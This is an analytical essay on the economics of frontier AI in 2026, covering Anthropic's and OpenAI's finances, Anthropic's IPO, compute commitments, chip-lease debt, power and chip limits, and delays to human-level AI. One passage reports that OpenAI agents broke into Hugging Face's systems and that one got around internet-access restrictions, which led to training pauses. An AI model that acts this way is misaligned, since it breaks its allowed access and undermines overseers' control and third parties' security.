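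Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can convert it at today's share price. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss without paying anybody. Existing shareholders lose out because they will own a smaller part of the company, but the loss is weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

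Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic lost $41.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.59 billion, and that $34.3 billion of the loss came from the same kind of charge.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving paying customers. After also subtracting partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents, up from 2 cents a year earlier. Those 66 cents have to cover research, staff and other expenses. Part of the improvement may be temporary, since Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and shortages help sellers keep prices up.

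Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are harder to compare than their profits. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a cloud company sells $100 of access and keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while the second gives $80 of revenue and the same profit. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so the difference is large.

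Reports also conflict about OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. But *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* says investors heard the $50 billion figure in September.

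The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, and growth of 50% a quarter would have raised that to about $49 billion by the end of September. Two months later, the run rate was still about $50 billion and OpenAI's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

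### How can a profitable model belong to a company that loses money?

A company pays to develop its next model while the current one is earning money. Suppose each model costs four times as much to develop as the last and, after running costs, earns twice its development cost in the following year.

| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
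| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4, with no new model | $32 billion | $0 | +$32 billion |

Every model makes a profit, but the company loses more each year until it stops developing new ones. If development costs only doubled each year, it would break even from the second year on.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that their companies are in roughly this position. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested the claim on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted all its revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left roughly $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing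 and administration used up nearly all of that, before counting the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft under a revenue-sharing deal.

OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Even if the whole $2 billion had gone towards that sum, recovering it would have taken about ten months, but OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with a successor after four. Sevilla and colleagues therefore think GPT-5 probably lost money over its lifetime, contrary to the two executives' claim.

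They acknowledge that their choice of four months of research is arbitrary, since models share much of the same research. They work at Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's more recent accounts look better on a similar test. In the first half of 2026, it kept about $10.7 billion after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. In the previous six months, it had spent about $5 billion on computing for all purposes. Adding the $2.9 billion that press reports gave for staff and everything else in the whole of 2025 brings the total to about $7.9 billion, still less than it kept. Its models therefore probably earned back the research that came just before them. Tom's Hardware reported that the company still made an operating loss, mainly because its research spending was growing fast.

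### Can a developer recover its costs before rivals catch up?

Short model lifetimes are the most serious threat to the return. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months. Open models were recently only four months behind the best closed ones. If the first human-level system cost $300 billion to develop and had a four-month lead, its builder would need $75 billion a month in profit to recover the cost in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in revenue in the whole third quarter of 2026. Many employers would probably still be testing the new system when rivals released their own.

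Competition also lowers the price developers can charge. Suppose a system can do a $120 task with $10 of computing. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $120. If two developers offered equally good systems, each could win the other's customers by charging a little less, and the price might fall close to $10. Customers would then receive most of the benefit.

OpenAI has already cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, according to Jin. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October the company introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. But lower prices don't always reduce margins. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% without reducing the company's margins, because the model was more efficient.

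A developer's profits could outlast its technical lead for several reasons. A rival with an equally good model still needs enough chips to serve customers, and while chips are scarce, neither company has much reason to start a price war. Developers can also specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming. If models learn continuously from a customer's work, a customer who switched suppliers would lose what the old model had learned.

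Anthropic's existing customers also spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, by the measure Financial Express reports. But its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that some of the revenue may come from developers who use Claude's outputs to train competing models. The filing doesn't give the amount.

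A developer also has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will want, so it can run out of money even if its system would eventually pay for itself. Amodei said early in 2026 that his company could go bankrupt if revenue growth arrived a year later than he had planned for, according to Hindustan Times.

Poor expected returns might not stop anyone from building human-level AI, though. Golub notes that companies may overinvest when they think the winner will take most of the market. A builder may also have aims besides profit. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose.

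### Do today's profits show that human-level AI would pay?

Anthropic's margins show that customers will pay far more than the running cost for systems that still fall short of human level. Better systems are therefore more likely to sell too, but the market so far is tiny compared with the world's wage bill. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, or 0.2% of that bill. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from software and office work, and other mental work may be harder to automate profitably, especially where employers can't check the results cheaply.

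OpenAI's losses are equally weak evidence that human-level AI would not pay for itself. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS, and serving free users accounted for almost half of OpenAI's running costs in 2025. The company could reduce its losses by offering less for free or spending less on research, though it might then fall behind its competitors.

Sevilla and colleagues use the taxi company Uber to explain why early losses need not be alarming. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. But OpenAI lost about $21 billion in just the second and third quarters of 2026, so its investors will have to either put in more money than Uber's did or see profits sooner.

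Comparing revenue with computing costs over time is more useful than looking at a single year's profit or loss. Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter, because revenue grew 47% while computing costs grew about 78%. Expensive short-term capacity explains part of that fall, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

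## Can the money, chips and power for larger systems be found?

A developer has to pay for chips and data centres, or promise to pay for them, before it can earn anything from the system trained on them. Yearly world spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Large technology companies at first paid for most of this out of their earnings, but the industry has since turned to lenders and the stock market for more money.

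### Earnings no longer cover the spending

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft do much of the building. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, rose from $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

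Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, was negative at three of the four companies, according to 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The full-year plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
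| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $207 billion | −$26 billion | $720–740 billion |

AI wasn't the only cause. Alphabet's quarter also included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of chips that it plans to sell.

A Reuters count in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* adds Oracle and covers January to September 2026. The five companies generated $542.9 billion of cash, 29% more than a year earlier, but their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding the cash they generated for the first time since 2011. If both growth rates continued for another year, the five would need about $410 billion from other sources in the same nine months of 2027.

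The companies have already drawn on one easy source of cash by cutting share buybacks, which return money to investors, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. The ratings agency S&P expects free cash flow at six large companies to stay negative through 2027 and recover by 2029.

### Anthropic's share sale

Developers without such earnings depend on investors. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering and a private share sale, both at $83 a share.

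| Shares | Number | Money raised | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares sold to the public | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | Existing holders |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.5 billion | |

Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees. The number of existing shares is exactly seven times the 3,378,378 that each of its seven founders planned to sell, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

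Early reports gave a smaller total. Hürriyet Daily News put the proceeds at $81 billion, already enough to make the listing the largest on record, and the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The $81 billion covers the 980 million shares that Anthropic priced on 18 November, before the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all supply computing or the parts for it. Some of their $26 billion will return to them as Anthropic pays for computing. If Anthropic fails, they could lose both their investment and a customer.

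### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Several totals for Anthropic's spending commitments appeared within six weeks. The Reuters and MarketWatch figures are from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft |
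| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware, after the first public filing | Its own estimate of the chip capacity on order |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, 26 October | Commitments plus possible further spending |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic blacked out its total in the first public filing, so journalists had to add up individual contracts with different terms. The last two figures are the most reliable, but they include spending that may never happen. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the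 capacity, but from March it can end its SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

The totals also leave out some spending. Anthropic expects to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD under contracts that don't fix an amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after September 2027 therefore average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it has to grow to about 1.7 times that level to cover these payments alone. Two more quarters of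 growth at the latest quarterly rate, 47%, would be enough.

Anthropic could also survive a bad year or two. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. With the money from the share sale, that makes about $264 billion, enough to meet the scheduled payments until mid-2029 if Anthropic's revenue covered only its other expenses.

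### Borrowing against future rent

Anthropic doesn't have to buy its computers outright. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion building programme in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme.

The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Lenders put the money into a company that exists only for this purpose. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. The chip supplier Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, and the lenders fall into three groups:

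| Group | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole debt was outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, group A1 would get its $6 billion back and A2 would get the other $14 billion. Broadcom would pay A2 the missing $10 billion, and group B would lose everything. Broadcom's promise and A2's right to be repaid before group B lower the interest rate on A2's $24 billion by 2.75 percentage points, which saves $660 million a year.

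Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for data centres at five sites, where Google guarantees part of the rent. Even with that guarantee, the loan for one site in New York State carries 7.75% annual interest.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors had lent this money largely before Anthropic's revenue took off, and some had lent without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners designed the scheme to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Chips for 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion at the price of the first gigawatt.

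One company's success is limited evidence for the whole industry, and the method depends on suppliers that can afford to give guarantees. A second chip-leasing deal on 26 October, worth $63 billion, could cost Broadcom about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying, on top of a maximum of $29 billion under the first. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted by UA.News, warns that guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. Still, banks agreed to the second deal, almost twice the size of the first, after investors had begun to worry about AI debt.

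### How long can frontier developers outgrow the chip supply?

A developer's computing can grow faster than the world's supply only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. With xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and other workloads.

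OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. At those rates a developer's share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = share today × (4 ÷ 3)^t

OpenAI and Anthropic would go from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and to 84% in five. If the five largest developers already use half and all grow this fast, they would reach 100% in about two and a half years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

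For computing to keep growing fourfold a year while computing per dollar rises 1.49-fold, the whole industry would then have to increase its spending 2.7-fold each year (4 ÷ 1.49). The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027 and assumes that world output, $118 trillion in 2025, grows 5% a year in dollar terms.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing bought | Spending in 2030 (share of world output) | Spending in 2032 (share of world output) |
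|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | $1 trillion (0.7%) | $1 trillion (0.6%) |
| 20% | 1.8 times | $1.7 trillion (1.1%) | $2.5 trillion (1.5%) |
| 70% | 2.5 times | $4.9 trillion (3.3%) | $14 trillion (8.6%) |
| 100% | 3 times | $8 trillion (5.3%) | $32 trillion (19%) |
| 170% | 4 times | $20 trillion (13%) | $143 trillion (86%) |

Capital expenditure at the large cloud companies has recently grown about 70% a year. Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output. If the 70% growth continued, AI would take about a third of that investment by 2032. The last row of the table is impossible unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion.

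A slowdown would not stop progress, though, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if yearly spending stayed flat, and each new batch would be better than the last.

These sums also show that a single very large training run is a smaller problem than a permanent growth rate. Cotra's method, with recent growth rates, pointed to a run of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030. Finishing it in nine months would take about $1.7 trillion of chips at *GATE*'s price, or $300 billion if chips kept getting cheaper at the usual pace. The $300 billion is less than a third of what the world now spends in a year, but one developer, or a few working together, would have to obtain all of it.

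### Power, memory, buildings and data

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
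| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, with power as the tightest limit, followed by chips. This is half the size of the run in the example above, a small difference given how wide the ranges are.

In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The loans behind Anthropic's programme came to about $34.5 billion per gigawatt for chips and $10.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings. At those rates, 4 to 16 gigawatts would cost roughly $180 billion to $720 billion. This estimate is somewhat too low, because the site developers also put in their own money.

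The electricity is cheap by comparison. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs $0.7 billion a year. But if $34.5 billion worth of chips sit in a warehouse for a year for lack of power, they lose about $9.5 billion of their value, at the rate Cottier and colleagues used. A developer can therefore afford several times the normal price for power to get connected sooner. A power shortage is more likely to delay a system than to make it unaffordable.

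Developers have found power quickly so far. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. That would be within the range projected for the largest training run of 2030, although OpenAI's capacity is spread over many sites and also has to serve customers.

Getting a site ready is harder than buying the electricity. Epoch AI points out that a site needs a grid connection, permits and a builder as well as land, which is partly why Anthropic's programme uses five sites and several developers. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

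Public opposition could add to the delays. AI shares fell after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won in states opposed to new data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, so that other customers don't have to.

Chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing* cites estimates that Nvidia and the memory maker Micron together accounted for a third of the profit growth of America's 500 largest listed companies in the third quarter. Such profits suggest that buyers are paying well above what the products cost to make, and they give manufacturers a reason to expand.

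The shortage has raised the price of computing, at least for now. The hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, after years of falling prices. With that increase, a run like Grok 4's would cost about $640 million instead of $490 million. The extra $150 million is a large sum for a developer, but a 30% rise is small compared with the tenfold differences between estimates of what human-level AI needs.

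Data is the hardest limit to estimate. Epoch AI's range for it is the widest in the table because nobody knows how far images, video and text written by other models can supplement human writing. Developers can also pay experts to write examples, or they can build software in which a model practises tasks.

Anthropic's revenue gives some indication of what good data is worth. Mint reports that the company attributes 5–7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion. These customers probably include laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, though not all of the money bought training data.

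### Dettmers and Fu on physical limits

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on cheap hardware, made a physical argument against human-level AI in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He wrote that moving data to where a chip can use it gets harder the further the data has to travel, and that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. This was affordable while chips also improved exponentially, but in his view graphics chips stopped making general gains in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as less precise arithmetic and faster memory. He expected these features to run out within a year or two, and building larger systems to stop being worthwhile as a result.

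Dettmers also thought that general AI must be able to do physical work and that collecting the data to train robots would cost too much. But human-level AI only has to do mental work.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist who writes software to make AI chips run faster, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepted that physical limits exist but argued that current systems are far from them. Recent training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' rated speed, while some older runs had managed about half. The models of the time had been trained on older chips and smaller clusters than those companies were installing, so they did not yet show what the newer hardware could do. He added that these models could already do valuable work, including some of his own specialised programming.

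Price data support parts of both positions. Computing per dollar rose two-and-a-half-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, a large gain for a technology that had supposedly levelled off. But much of the gain came in one jump, and some probably came from less precise arithmetic, as Dettmers would expect. Without further gains, the industry would have to quadruple its spending each year to quadruple its computing, and would be spending $64 trillion in 2030, far more than investors could supply.

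Fu is probably right that developers waste a lot of computing, since Denain and Wu assumed similarly low speeds for most training. But doubling chips' speed from 20% to 40% of their rated speed would sustain the recent growth in training compute for only about five months.

If Dettmers's argument is correct, growth in computing will soon slow. His conclusion that human-level AI will not happen also depends on it needing more computing than the industry can buy before then, and nobody knows how much it needs. His forecast of one or two years runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right about the chips.

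### The market falls of autumn 2026

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall ever, after the company reported its spending. AI shares fell again in November when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and recovered when he returned. Two days later, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reported that they were falling again. Some of this nervousness had little to do with the cost of AI. Interest rates had risen generally (Investing News Network, *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review*, 2026), and investors feared stricter regulation after the elections.

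Lenders' doubts are more relevant, because the industry now relies on debt. AI companies have issued more than $500 billion of it in 2026, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The extra interest that investors demand, compared with safe bonds, rose by very different amounts in the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Typical rise in extra interest (percentage points) |
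|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 5.57 |

Investors still lend readily to companies with large earnings. Riskier data-centre borrowers pay almost 10% interest, and three companies have postponed their stock-market listings, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt*. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yield about 17.5%, so it plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027. It still expects to borrow at 7–7.5% if it offers its chips as security.

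Higher interest rates add less to the cost of computing than these figures may suggest. Suppose a company borrows $34.5 billion for a gigawatt of chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years. It pays $8.1 billion a year at 5.75% interest, $9.1 billion at 10% and $10.9 billion at 17.5%. The chips cost about a third more at the highest rate than at the lowest. A year's improvement in computing per dollar would offset that increase, so the greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all.

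### Why did developers pause training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, citing safety and security rather than financial trouble.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved alignment and security.

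Companies don't always disclose all their reasons, but a shortage of money is unlikely to be one here, since Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the same quarter. The pauses do show that safety can add to the cost of development, because a company that rents chips usually has to pay for them whether or not it uses them.

### What would a funding collapse change?

Without new money from lenders and shareholders, the largest companies could maintain nearly all their capital expenditure, but could increase it only as their earnings grew. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle generated cash at an annual rate of about $724 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as they spent on capital expenditure.

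Companies with smaller earnings or large debts would be in more trouble. CoreWeave and the data-centre developers might have to sell chips cheaply, which would hurt their lenders but lower the price of computing for everyone else. OpenAI would have to reduce its losses quickly. Anthropic has enough money for a few years, unless its customers also cut their spending.

A halt in spending growth would probably delay human-level AI. At recent rates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, the largest training run would pass the median for Cotra's medium lessons in late 2030. If spending on the largest run stopped growing at the start of 2027, it would pass that point in early 2033, about two and a half years later. Each year, chips would still provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms would still become three times as efficient, so effective compute would grow about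 4.2-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

Smaller budgets for experiments would probably also slow the improvement of algorithms to some extent, which would lengthen the delay. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the same point would not arrive until about mid-2035.
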